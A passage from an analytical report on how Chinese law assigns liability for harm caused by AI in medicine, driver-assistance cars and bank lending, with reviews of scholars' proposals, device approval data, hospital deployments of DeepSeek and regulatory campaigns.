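But a missed nodule does not prove a defect, because the detector misses one in ten even when it works as approved. If the instructions give that figure, the maker can use the argument that succeeded in Taizhou. The patient has a much stronger case if the instructions claimed that the detector finds 90% of nodules of this size but it finds only 70%.

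So a patient at a village clinic could lose against both the doctor, because nobody could expect more from such a clinic, and the software maker, because the software performed as described. Each result is reasonable on its own, but the patient would get no compensation.

If the hospital's care and the device were both at fault, the 2017 interpretation lets the patient collect the full amount from either the hospital or the device maker. This gives the patient more protection than the cyclist, who can collect only the maker's share from the maker.

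The patient would be worse off if the doctor had relied on a general-purpose language model. Such a model is probably not a registered device, and the Hangzhou court would treat it as a service, so the patient would have to prove that its developer was careless. The patient would probably do better to sue only the hospital.

### Proving fault inside a black box

The Supreme People's Court chose the fault rule so that heavy liability would not discourage innovation while AI is at an early stage, the *People's Daily* (2026) reported. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on law and AI at Tsinghua University, defended the choice in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), arguing that developers would lose their enthusiasm if they constantly risked blame.

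This argument has some merit, especially for small developers who cannot predict every use of their models, but it is weaker for large companies. *People's Court Daily* puts the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and an industry that large can buy insurance. The court's adjudication committee, which approved the opinions, also insisted that companies may not take the profits without accepting the responsibility.

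The main objection is that victims often cannot prove fault. The developer has the test results, the training records and the staff who understand them, while the victim may have only a screenshot. The law professor Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"*, welcomes the opinions but argues that the standard for judging fault is still not workable enough. Ji Xuehong, who researches the car industry at North China University of Technology, told *National Business Daily* that the side with more information should carry more of the burden of proof.

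The opinions partly address this by giving courts access to the evidence. Under Article 11, judges can order carmakers, sellers and operators to produce true and complete driving records, as far as the case requires. Zhao notes that in copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce evidence about its training data. Article 17 requires judges to use technical experts and to guide the parties on what they need to prove. If a company withholds evidence without good reason, China's general rules on civil evidence allow the court to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

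This answer is fairly convincing for cars. New cars with these systems must have a data recorder, so a judge knows what to ask for. The record can show whether the system braked or when it switched off. It may not show why an end-to-end network mistook a cyclist for a shadow, but under product liability the cyclist needs to prove that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless.

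It is much weaker for online services and bank models. An expert could easily cost more than the 9,999 yuan at stake in Hangzhou, so few people with small losses would get as far as asking for disclosure. A court also cannot order a company to produce records that no longer exist. If the bank deleted the delivery driver's file after six months under its normal policy, which the NFRA's opinions may allow, the judge would have little reason to hold the deletion against the bank.

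## What Chinese scholars in these fields argue

Several Chinese scholars start from the problem that the people who are supposed to check an AI system often can't. They disagree about who should then pay for its mistakes and whether a bank should be free to use a model that nobody can explain.

This section draws on free-to-read texts found through web searches, mostly from 2025 and 2026, so they are not a systematic sample. Most are about medicine. Several are in English, and scholars writing for foreign reviewers may choose different arguments from those writing for a Chinese medical journal. The searches found no full academic article on self-driving cars or factory AI, so the views on cars come from public comments by law professors and an industry researcher.

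### What a doctor should tell the patient

Article 1219 of the Civil Code requires Chinese doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment. Before surgery and other special treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain clear consent. In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang Chi (2026) uses a court case to show that a hospital can break this duty without making any medical mistake. In 1999, surgeons removed a fatty lump from a patient's eye, and the eyelid drooped afterwards. The treatment was sound, but the court ruled that the hospital had violated the patient's rights by not clearly warning of this complication.

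Zhang Chi, of Tianjin University Law School, argues that AI makes doctors' duty to inform patients much harder to fulfil. Doctors now also have to explain the software's suggestion, the data behind it, and the reasons for following or rejecting it. A doctor who doesn't understand the model can only pass on its answer. Others may protect themselves by listing every technical risk, which leaves the patient more confused. Doctors have some reason to be defensive, since failures to inform play a part in 13.72% of medical disputes, according to research Zhang cites.

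The NMPA's device classes, such as Class III, determine what evidence a maker needs, but not whether a surgeon should describe a robot's limits to the patient. Zhang Chi calls China's regulation of medical AI "rather rudimentary" for this reason. Zhang describes the gap fairly but criticizes the wrong regulator, because the NHC, not the NMPA, oversees what doctors tell patients. TC260's draft guide of June 2026 would fill part of the gap by having doctors tell patients how far AI is involved in their care.

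Zhang Chi proposes sorting medical AI by how autonomous its decisions are and how much it changes the doctor-patient relationship.

| Type of AI | Example | What the doctor tells the patient | Who answers for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Software that types up a consultation | Nothing special | The doctor |
| Advisor | Software that assesses strokes from brain scans | That AI took part, how uncertain it is, and why the doctor followed or rejected it | The doctor for the decision, the developer for defects in the algorithm |
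| Collaborative | An intensive-care system that predicts a crisis and proposes treatment | How the doctor and the AI reach a decision together, and what remains uncertain | Largely the patient, if the doctor explained enough |
| Autonomous | A highly automated surgical robot | What the AI will do on its own, with specific consent | Mainly the patient if the AI kept to what the patient authorised, and mainly the developer if it did not |

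The principle is that doctors' responsibility should grow with their control over the decision and shrink as the model becomes more opaque. This works well for the first two types. A doctor who signs a badly transcribed record could have read it first, but one who carefully reviews a stroke assessment may still be unable to notice a flaw in the algorithm.

The last two types are much harder to defend. They protect the doctor who can't check the system by moving the loss to the patient, who knows even less about it. Zhang Chi's own example of collaborative AI, at Tianjin Haihe Hospital, shows the difficulty. The system raises an alarm and proposes an intervention, and a smart pump gives the drug once the doctor confirms the plan. The doctor clearly makes the final decision, and many patients in intensive care are in no state to make one.

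A patient who accepts that one operation in a hundred leads to bleeding has not agreed to bear the cost of somebody else's mistake, such as a software fault. The Civil Code voids contract terms that excuse a party from liability for injuring the other, so a hospital or developer probably could not rely on a signed form to avoid liability. Zhang would keep the developer liable in proportion to its fault, but the patient would still have to prove that fault.

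### The doctor as the person to blame

Hospitals normally have a doctor recheck what the software produces. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Legal Risk Assessment and Prevention in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Health Care*, published in a medical journal of Sichuan University, that this arrangement is unstable. If doctors verify every result, the software saves little time and may even add work and new errors. If they don't, the software gradually replaces judgments it was only meant to assist. Two of the four authors work on medical data at the university's West China Hospital, and the other two teach at Communist Party schools.

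Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day at six minutes each, which takes six hours. Checking only the marks made by a nodule detector might take two minutes per scan, or two hours in total. Reading every scan in full and then checking the marks might take seven minutes per scan, or seven hours. A hospital that bought the detector to save time will plan for close to two hours, but the radiologist's signature implies the seven-hour check. If a patient later sues, the signature is the easiest evidence to find.

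Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, call this extra work the "verification burden". Two work at West China Hospital, in rehabilitation and medical informatics, and the third works at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. They also warn that doctors who leave diagnosis to AI may gradually lose the skill they need when it fails. Their evidence includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

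They propose that each hospital decide in advance how much AI may do in each task. Tier 0 includes the final diagnosis and the dose of a chemotherapy drug, where AI may offer options but a doctor must reason independently and sign. Tier 1 covers drafts and summaries, which need only a brief check. In tier 2, AI suggests possible diagnoses or warns of drug interactions, and a doctor must accept or reject each suggestion. Tier 3 lets software carry out simple steps, such as scheduling a follow-up, within fixed rules. A task moves to a stricter tier if the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

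This is a sensible use of limited attention. A doctor with an hour for checking is better off using most of it on three chemotherapy doses than dividing it equally among sixty letters.

Pan and colleagues also argue that each party should be accountable for what it controls. The doctor answers for judgment in the individual case, the hospital for testing the software locally and monitoring it, and the developer for the software's design and known limits. So if a hospital installed a model without testing it on its own patients, the doctor on duty should not take the blame for that.

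Tier 1 is the weakest part of the scheme, as one of the paper's own examples shows. An AI tool summarises the history of a patient who is short of breath and leaves out a recent change of medication. The summary reads well, and the doctor bases a diagnosis on it. The scheme puts summaries of medication history in tier 1 because they are supposedly easy to verify, but a doctor can find an omission only by going back to the original record. The same problem arises when the detector fails to mark a nodule.

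The framework is also untested. Pan and colleagues present it as a concept without new data, and they warn that it could cause alert fatigue and be difficult for hospitals with few staff. Staffing matters in China because national policy would put AI into almost every village clinic, and a clinic with one doctor can't convene a pharmacist, a nurse and a specialist to review a risky recommendation.

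Doctors themselves seem worried about blame. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, a 2026 survey of physicians, found that unclear accountability was one of their three main concerns, along with privacy and the loss of patients' trust. It also reported that 37.5% of hospitals had no standard procedures for reviewing the ethics of AI. The survey shows that concern about accountability extends beyond law schools, but it isn't evidence that courts are punishing doctors for errors they could not have caught.

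One hospital's rules illustrate how a safeguard can push doctors towards agreeing with an AI model. A branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital uses a language model to classify patients' syndromes, the patterns of symptoms on which traditional treatment depends. According to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (2026), software first compares the model's answer with the patient's symptoms and test results. A doctor with at least three years' experience in the specialty then accepts, changes or rejects it, and the patient's record always contains the version the doctor approved.

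The doctor has full power to overrule the model, but must record a reason to change its answer or write a new classification to reject it. Accepting the answer takes no extra work, so it is the easiest choice on a busy ward, and the doctor's name is then on the result. The hospital could easily correct this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases.

### Who should pay the patient

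Yang and colleagues divide harm from medical AI into three situations. If the software or hardware was defective, its developer or supplier should pay. If the hospital or its doctors were careless, for example because they didn't know what the software was approved for, the hospital should pay. If both a defect and carelessness contributed, the supplier and the hospital should be jointly liable, so that the patient can collect the full amount from either. The two would then divide the cost, with help from an expert committee.

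The proposal would help patients because they could be paid without first working out what happened inside the model. If a hospital and a software maker together caused a loss of 600,000 yuan, the patient could collect all of it from the hospital, which could argue with the maker afterwards. However, the Supreme People's Court's 2017 interpretation already allows this when careless treatment and a defective device combine to cause harm, so the proposal would change little for ordinary devices. It also would not help a patient whose doctor was careful and whose software performed as described.

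The more original idea is an algorithm review committee of technical experts, hospitals and regulators. It would compare a model with a list of permitted purposes, and the developer would have to explain its data and methods in plain language. After hospitals started using the model, the committee would check the model's results, either routinely or after a complaint from a doctor or patient. The complaints procedure is probably the most useful part, because a patient who can't afford an expert witness could still get somebody qualified to examine the algorithm.

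But Yang and colleagues also suggest that this committee could decide how much of the blame each party bears, which would give it a conflict of interest. If a patient sued over a detector the committee had cleared, it could find the detector defective only by admitting that its own review had missed something. A separate appraisal committee, which they mention as another option, would be much better.

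Peng, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Reshaping modern medicine*, say that liability among doctors, hospitals and developers is unsettled. All three work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, or its affiliated hospital. They read the Interim Measures on generative AI as placing responsibility mainly on service providers, including hospitals that deploy a model. That reading probably goes too far, because the Measures cover only services offered to the public and do not decide who compensates an injured patient.

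Existing cases don't give much guidance either. Zhang Chi discusses a patient who died after robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer in 2023. The court held the hospital liable for 50% of the damages, and Zhang criticises the judges for not examining what the robot contributed. The facts only weakly support this criticism. According to the forensic assessment, the hospital had underestimated how ill the patient was and failed to monitor the patient properly after the operation, so the robot may not have contributed to the death.

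Neither Zhang Chi nor Yang and colleagues would make developers pay for every mistake regardless of defect or fault. Zhang worries that heavy penalties would stifle new technology, as the Supreme People's Court did when it chose its fault rule. That worry is probably exaggerated for widely used products. If one scan in 10,000 led to a payment of 500,000 yuan, the average cost would be 50 yuan per scan. A developer could insure against such payments and include the cost in its price. It would also have a direct reason to reduce missed nodules.

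A stronger objection is that such a rule would treat software more harshly than people. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 150 nodules in 1,000 without being careless, and a radiologist with the detector misses 100. If the developer had to pay for all 100 and nobody paid for the 150, leaving the detector off would be cheaper, but 50 more patients would go undiagnosed. A compensation fund covering errors made with or without the detector would avoid this, though it would cost more. Zhang Chi mentions insurance and compensation funds when discussing international guidance but does not incorporate either into the four types.

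### Strict liability and proof for cars

Carmakers already face no-fault liability for defective cars, so the argument about cars is mainly over proof and the moment of handover.

Sun Haoliang justifies the stricter rule on the ground that such cars act directly on people and property. That distinction is easy for judges to apply, but physical form is a poor guide to danger, since a chatbot's advice on a drug dose can also kill someone.

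Ji Xuehong, a car-industry researcher at North China University of Technology, wants the side with more information to carry more of the burden of proof. Patients harmed by a medical device already have roughly this advantage, because the defendants have to prove that the device wasn't defective, whereas a cyclist hit by a car normally has to prove that the car was defective. This difference seems hard to justify, especially when the carmaker holds most of the data. The main counterargument is that the driver may have interfered with the car, as Wang did with the monitoring system in Guiding Case 271, but the carmaker could use the car's records to prove any interference.

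If the joint liability that Yang and colleagues recommend for medicine were applied to traffic, the cyclist who lost 1 million yuan could collect all of it from a carmaker that was only 30% responsible. The maker would have to recover 700,000 yuan from a driver who was looking at a phone and may have no money. That is hard on the maker, but somebody has to bear the risk that the driver can't pay, and a large company can do so more easily than an injured cyclist.

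Zhang Chi's authorisation rule does much worse. Applied to a robotaxi, it would make a passenger who tapped "agree" before the trip mainly responsible for their own injuries in a crash, as long as the car had stayed within its approved conditions. Few people would accept that, and a pedestrian hit by the car would not have agreed to anything. Unlike passengers, patients discuss the risks with a doctor first, but they have no more control over the machine.

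Zheng Fei wants clearer rules on storing data, which would help to show that the motorway driver grabbed the wheel one second before swerving. Courts or lawmakers would still have to decide whether one second is enough to make the driver responsible. A rule that the maker remains responsible for a fixed period after the driver takes the wheel, say five seconds, would be simple to apply, but it would also protect a driver who seized the wheel for no reason.

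### Whether a bank should have to explain its model

Zhang Runchi, Yue and colleagues (2026) make the fullest Chinese argument for compulsory explanations in *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They trace the difficulty of explaining financial models to four causes.

The first is that a deep network transforms its inputs so many times that the results no longer correspond to ideas such as income or debt. The second is that the training data can contain old biases that nobody has labelled. In one cited study, the training data included too many high earners. Explanations of the model became 18% less consistent, and the model overestimated the default risk of people with low incomes by 12.7%.

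The third cause is that the bank trains the model for accurate predictions or profit, while the regulator needs the bank to explain the model's decisions. Training gives no credit for reasons that a customer or an inspector could follow. Suppose an opaque model lowers the default rate on 10,000 loans of 80,000 yuan each from 3% to 2.8%. The bank avoids 20 defaults and saves up to 1.6 million yuan. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers who were refused for no good reason, so a development team paid for accuracy will choose the opaque model.

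Zhang Runchi and colleagues argue that a bank should make explainability a design requirement before anyone builds the model, and judge its developers on explainability as well as accuracy. This is better than relying on a human review at the end, because a loan officer can't explain the decisions of a model that wasn't designed to be explainable.

The fourth cause is that banks keep retraining their models as markets and customers change, and each new version may weigh the same facts differently. Suppose the bank refuses the delivery driver in January, retrains its model in March and receives the driver's complaint in April. If staff run the file through the new model, they may get a clear explanation that doesn't apply to the January refusal. To explain that refusal, the bank has to keep the January version and the data it used. The NFRA's opinions require logs of a model's changes, but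 these may not be enough to rerun the old model.

Even for a model that doesn't change, two respectable methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. One of them, SHAP, divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 10% for a typical applicant, 30% for one with high debts, 20% for one with missed payments and 50% for one with both. High debts add 20 percentage points if counted first and 30 if counted after missed payments, so SHAP gives them the average, 25. Missed payments add 10 or 20 points, so their share is 15. The two shares add up to the whole increase from 10% to 50%.

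A second method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. If the model treats all debts above half of income alike, and this applicant's debts are 80% of income, small changes to the debts don't change the score. LIME may then give debts little weight even though SHAP ranks them first. Neither result is wrong, because SHAP measures how much the debts contributed to the risk, while LIME measures how much a small change from their current level would affect it.

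Zhang Runchi and colleagues cite a study of credit models in which two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, differed on why the same loan was refused. SHAP gave the debt-to-income ratio as the main reason, while LIME put more emphasis on the age of the business. When the researchers grouped borrowers by each method's explanations, agreement between the two groupings was only 0.5 to 0.65, which counts as low to moderate.

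These scholars want lawmakers to respond with compulsory rules. Banks would have to assess the explainability of their models and report regularly to the regulator, and independent auditors would check the results. Borrowers would get a short, understandable reason for a decision and a right to object to it. In consumer lending, the scholars put explainability ahead of accuracy and would accept somewhat worse predictions. They would allow less explainable models for forecasting asset prices.

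The right to object would help the delivery driver, who has no such right under the NFRA's 32 points. The regular reports are less convincing given the evidence about SHAP and LIME, because a bank that had to file an explanation could run both methods and submit whichever result looked better. Zhang Runchi and colleagues recognise this problem and call for technical standards, but they do not settle which method a standard should prefer. The most useful explanation for a refused borrower is often a statement of what would have changed the decision, such as debts below 40% of income, rather than the output of either method.

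Lin (2026), a law scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues for a slower approach in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector*. Regulators would begin with general principles, test practical methods with banks, and only then write binding rules, with stricter demands for riskier uses. Lin wrote the draft in February 2026. The NFRA's opinions, issued four months later, closed part of the gap the draft describes for models that only bank staff use.

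Lin's strongest point is that supervisors often apply the same qualitative requirements to all of China's banking institutions, of which there are about 4,000, regardless of size. Lin predicts that small rural banks, which can't afford the complex explainability reviews that suit a global bank, will produce documents that look right without changing what they do. Lin calls this "performative compliance". The prediction is plausible, but Lin infers it mainly from how Chinese supervisors apply international banking rules. Lin's interviewees were mostly officials and managers in Singapore, who are not well placed to know what happens in small rural banks in China.

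A lighter rule for small banks would also leave their customers with less protection, even though small banks probably understand their vendors' models the least. Sharing the testing would make more sense. If 200 small banks use the same credit model, one independent laboratory could test it for all of them, and each bank would only have to check that the results hold for its own borrowers.

Lin would make senior managers personally responsible for the AI in their area, whereas most proposals for human review place responsibility lower down. Managers would have to investigate the AI before use and have the power and technical ability to switch it off. This is fairer than blaming a loan officer, because managers decide which model to buy and how much time each file gets. But Lin also reports that financial firms in Hong Kong doubt whether their senior managers have the expertise for this.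 A manager who can't understand the model may just require a more junior employee to sign off as well.

### Criticism of regulators and official language

Lin is the most openly critical of these scholars. Lin's paper compares AI in banking with peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched borrowers with private lenders. Chinese regulators first left the industry alone, then shut it down when it threatened social stability. Lin fears a similar jump from too little regulation to too much. The comparison is a useful warning, but many of the lending sites were unlicensed, whereas banks already have a supervisor that can inspect them.

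Scholars at mainland institutions tend to phrase criticism as a need for further improvement. Zhang Runchi and colleagues describe gaps in the law and propose clauses to fill them, without accusing any regulator of failing. Yang and colleagues present their proposals as a response to Party decisions on AI safety and repeat the official goal of building a "Healthy China". They also point out that doctors can't recheck everything. This undermines a national policy that relies on doctors to do so, but they never draw that conclusion.

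Zhao Fuchun heads a digital-economy research centre at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao's *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance* (2026) praises China for contributing "Chinese wisdom" to the world, but also identifies problems with slow legislation, fragmented regulation and data that hospitals don't share. It warns of a "responsibility vacuum" in which injured patients struggle to get compensation and hospitals hesitate to use AI because they fear unlimited liability.

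The white paper also grades five economies. China gets B+ for its rules, its capabilities and its results, and B for learning from those results. It matches the United States on rules and is below it in every other category. It is below the European Union on rules and learning, level with it on capabilities and ahead of it on results. This is a fairly frank judgment for a Chinese institute to publish, but the grades are weak as measurements because they reflect the team's qualitative opinion of each economy.

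Zhao Fuchun objects that a maker could release many small software updates, none of which needs approval, that add up to a large change. For example, a nodule detector's recall could fall from 90% to 86% in four one-point steps. With 1,000 nodules in each test, no single step would be statistically significant, but the total fall would be. The NMPA's 2019 review points should catch this, because they compare a new version with the performance the NMPA approved. A maker that compared each version only with the previous one would miss it.

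The white paper is too confident about the ban on AI prescriptions, which Zhao Fuchun credits with preventing major lawsuits so far. Lawsuits may be rare because patients don't know that AI was involved or can't prove that it harmed them. The ban hasn't stopped everyone. Zhang Chi describes a Shanghai pharmacy chain that used an AI system on an online hospital platform to generate 350 fake prescriptions for human albumin, a blood product, in four days.

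## What approvals, deployments and accidents show about the rules in practice

Chinese regulators seem to follow their rules fairly closely when they approve medical AI. There is much less evidence about what happens once a product is in use, when a doctor, driver or loan officer is supposed to catch its mistakes.

### The devices on the market

In *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, Zhang and Yan (2026) counted 154 AI devices approved by 30 June 2025. They searched a database of medical products for terms such as "deep learning" and "algorithm", checked the results by hand and compared them with an earlier list. Approvals rose from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, with 20 more in the first half of 2025.

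Of these devices, 123 are in Class III, the highest-risk class. The other 31 are in Class II, which provincial regulators can approve. Regulators approve the two classes on very different evidence.

| Main clinical evidence | Class III | Class II | All devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical trial | 116 (94.3%) | 2 (6.5%) | 118 (76.6%) |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 (4.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 13 (8.4%) |
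| Exempt from clinical evaluation | 2 (1.6%) | 21 (67.7%) | 23 (14.9%) |

The NMPA evidently takes clinical evidence seriously for high-risk products, since nearly all of them went through a trial. Most exempt products are image-processing software, for which an exemption is often reasonable. But Class II products made up 35% of approvals in early 2025 (7 of 20), up from 11.5% in 2022, so a growing share of medical AI may reach hospitals without a trial. Zhang and Yan want clearer criteria for exemptions and stricter proof that a new product is equivalent to an existing one.

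A 2026 report by the industry association APACMed and Tsinghua University gives a lower total of about 142 approvals by September 2025. It puts just over 86% of them, or roughly 122 devices, in Class III, almost the same as Zhang and Yan's 123. The two counts therefore differ mainly in the number of Class II devices, perhaps because provincial approvals are harder to collect.

All 154 devices are for health professionals to use, not patients. This fits the rule that a doctor makes the decision, but an approval doesn't show what the doctor does with the device's result.

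A count of approvals also doesn't show how widely hospitals use each product. Lung-nodule detectors are the most common type, with 14 approvals. United Imaging says more than 2,000 hospitals have its detector. Some of the others may have hardly any users. United Imaging also says its software raises the detection rate by about 32% and reading speed by about 26%, but these figures don't cover false alarms.

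Four makers (Yukun, United Imaging, Infervision and Deepwise) hold 59 of the approvals, or 38.3%. This makes inspection easier, because a regulator can cover 59 devices by checking four companies. It also means that one bad update could affect many hospitals at once.

Zhang and Yan identified no safety-related recalls among the 154 devices. They cite a study which found that 5.8% of AI devices authorised in the United States had been recalled, mostly because of software problems. At that rate, China would have had about nine recalls. Chinese devices are newer, which may explain part of the gap, but Zhang and Yan also point to differences in data transparency. The absence of recalls is therefore weak evidence that the devices work well in use. Approval records wouldn't show whether performance fell after installation either.

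### DeepSeek in hospitals

Hospitals adopted language models much faster than makers won device approvals. Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by early March 2025. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that more than 830 had installed a local copy by June. Developers moved just as quickly, and *Shanghai's Top Hospitals Race to Deploy Medical LLMs* (Qian, 2025) puts the number of medical language models in China at around 300, half of them released in the first half of 2025.

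Many of these models seem to fall outside device approval because they work only on text. National policy encouraged hospitals to use AI but did not require them to adopt it this quickly. Wang and Zhou found no policy document to support a published claim that the NHC had ordered all tertiary hospitals, the highest tier, to integrate AI by 2025.

For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek deployments at 48 of them. The hospitals intended 35 of these systems to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication, so a mistake could affect a patient's care.

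Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned an assessment before launch. Thirteen gave results, and none explained how the hospital had carried out the assessment. On 29 March 2025, a group of Chinese experts published a consensus that asked hospitals to assess clinical needs, data quality and infrastructure, and legal and ethical risks before installing such a model. At least 37 of the 58 systems were in place by then.

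The hospitals that gave figures reported diagnostic accuracy of 90% to 100%. In published studies that compared DeepSeek's answers with a known correct diagnosis, accuracy ranged from 62% to 88.9%. The hospitals may have chosen easier cases or adapted the model to their own patients, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the methods.

The published studies aren't strong either. Half of the 27 that Jiang and colleagues reviewed used 21 test cases or fewer. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 70% and 99%. None of the studies tested a system that one of the hospitals had deployed. In a separate review of DeepSeek in medicine, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found mostly low-quality evidence from simulations, and few prospective or randomised trials.

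Only one of the 48 hospitals reported a rule that made the doctor ultimately accountable. Doctors are responsible for diagnoses under existing rules, and a hospital's announcement is partly advertising, so the lack of a reported rule at the other 47 doesn't mean that software decides there. But a patient who reads these announcements will rarely learn how a doctor is supposed to check the model.

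Human review also helps only if the reviewer can improve on the model's answer. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* describes a single-centre study of 200 emergency intensive-care cases. Interns made more accurate diagnoses with DeepSeek's help, but DeepSeek alone was faster and more accurate. The study used past cases, so it can't show what would happen on a busy ward. Still, an intern who overrules the model may often be wrong, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to a senior doctor.

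Many small clinics have no senior doctor, and their data may be worse too. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites high error rates in Chinese electronic medical records, including in diagnoses. A model given a patient's file with a wrong diagnosis may repeat the error convincingly.

### What doctors report

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues surveyed 456 critical-care doctors in December 2024 and a separate group of 372 a year later (*The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). The share using generative AI rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, while the share with any formal training in it barely changed, from 13.2% to 13.7%. Of the 51 trained doctors in the second group, only three said their training had covered how to verify the medical accuracy of the AI's answers.

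In both surveys, about 86% of the doctors were concerned about over-reliance on AI. Yet in the second, 42.2% said they would trust the AI when it contradicted their own clinical judgment, down from 50.4% in the first. If they had not yet formed a judgment, 65.3% said they would trust it, up from 56.8%. The doctors were answering general questions, not making real decisions, and they may sometimes be right to trust an AI that contradicts them. Still, their answers suggest that doctors should form their own view before they see the AI's.

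The 94.1% is probably too high for Chinese doctors in general, because Zhou and colleagues recruited senior doctors with teaching duties at major hospitals, through WeChat groups and academic conferences. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also used a convenience sample, of 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions. Although 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, 80.4% had never used it to help write clinical records.

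The two surveys are compatible because one covered any generative AI and the other covered one model and one task. Together they show why the number of deployments is a poor measure of use. A hospital may install a system that few doctors open, while its doctors use a different chatbot on their phones.

Doctors were worried about liability before DeepSeek. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* reports a survey of 600 doctors in 19 provinces, conducted between June and August 2024. Of these, 75.7% agreed that an AI misdiagnosis would leave accountability unclear. Only 16.8% said their hospital had a standard ethics review for AI, and 45.7% didn't know. Doctors at hospitals with such a review were more concerned about unclear liability. The review may make doctors more aware of the problem without solving it.

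Public debate offers little help in deciding who is responsible when medical AI makes a mistake. Experts interviewed by the *People's Daily* reporters 杨 and 陆 for *AI+医疗,前景可期更需厘清边界* said that the hospital is always the first responsible party. Geng Funeng, a drug-company chairman and member of the national legislature, said that doctors must bear full responsibility for patient safety. *Delegates Urge Stronger Oversight of AI in Healthcare at Two Sessions* (Qian, 2026) reports that the cardiologist Ge Junbo considers the question of liability for AI errors still unanswered.

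Wang and Zhou found no liability dispute over medical AI software in China's public case database. They did find a detailed online report of a fake lawsuit, described as the country's "first" over AI misdiagnosis and supposedly heard in Beijing on 13 March 2025, with a family claiming 3 million yuan. Real disputes may exist outside the database, because many medical disputes end in mediation and leave no public judgment.

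Chinese doctors probably do make the final decision in most cases, at least formally. It is much more doubtful whether they have the time and training to judge the AI's answer. The most useful missing data are how often doctors change that answer and how often they are right to do so. Some hospitals could collect these data with fairly little effort. The Shenzhen ward that uses a language model to classify patients' syndromes already requires doctors to record a reason for each change, so it could compare a sample of those changes with how the patients fared.

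### A fatal crash and the first Level 3 permits

On 29 March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on when the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within a few seconds.

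At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres a second, so a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes very hard, at 8 m/s², needs almost 100 metres to stop. Under the Level 2 rules, the driver was legally in charge throughout but had very little time to correct the car.

The crash raised concerns about advertising that presented cars as able to drive themselves, and the government warned leading carmakers that it would enforce safety rules more strictly, according to AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). MIIT published its detailed draft standard for Level 2 systems that September. The final standard takes effect in January 2027, 21 months after the crash, and until then carmakers can keep selling new cars that do not meet it.

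MIIT was much more cautious with Level 3. In December 2025 it gave the first permits to two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The Changan could drive itself only in traffic jams, at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing. The Arcfox could drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Designated operators ran the cars, so private buyers could not use the function freely.

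The low speeds make it easier to handle a driver's failure to take over. With the ten-second warning and gentle braking in UN Regulation No. 157, a car at 50 km/h travels about 160 metres between the start of the warning and a full stop, compared with about 375 metres at 100 km/h. Starting at low speeds was sensible, especially as the mandatory standard for Level 3 does not take effect until July 2027.

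The permits show that MIIT was willing to restrict where and how fast these cars drive themselves, but not whether drivers respond to takeover requests. To show that, the operators would have to publish the number of requests, the response times and how often the car had to stop by itself. Even a good record at 50 km/h would be limited evidence about motorway speeds.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

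On 27 August 2026, MIIT, the police ministry, the environment ministry and the market regulator began a one-year national campaign on vehicle quality. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, inspectors are to check whether carmakers have adequately tested and validated their driver-assistance and automated-driving functions and considered foreseeable misuse. They are also to check protections for data security, cybersecurity and AI safety.

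Two other checks address problems from earlier cases. Inspectors check whether a maker's advertising matches what the car can do, which was the main public concern after the Anhui crash. They also check that makers keep complete logs for accident investigations.

The campaign suggests that four agencies consider poor validation a serious risk, but it is not evidence that they have found it in any particular car. Overall results are unlikely before the campaign ends in August 2027. The campaign's effect will depend on what inspectors accept as "adequate". From January, they can check new Level 2 models against the mandatory standard, which is firmer than a manufacturer's own test plan. In October, the same four agencies proposed further requirements for testing innovative vehicle designs, including automotive software, and took comments until 10 November.

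The rule that drivers of Level 2 cars remain responsible matches practice only loosely. The Anhui driver had only seconds to act, and the drunk man in Guiding Case 271 defeated the monitoring and went to sleep. Two cases can't show how common either problem is. Regulators could find out by comparing crashes per kilometre with the system on and off, on similar roads. Comparing all driving would be misleading, because drivers use these systems most on motorways, where there are usually fewer crashes per kilometre.

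AI in factories, power grids and mines is even harder to judge. The official targets are for numbers of models, agents and applications. An inspector would need records of wrong commands, manual overrides and emergency shutdowns to tell whether operators really control these systems.

### Supervision of banks and insurers

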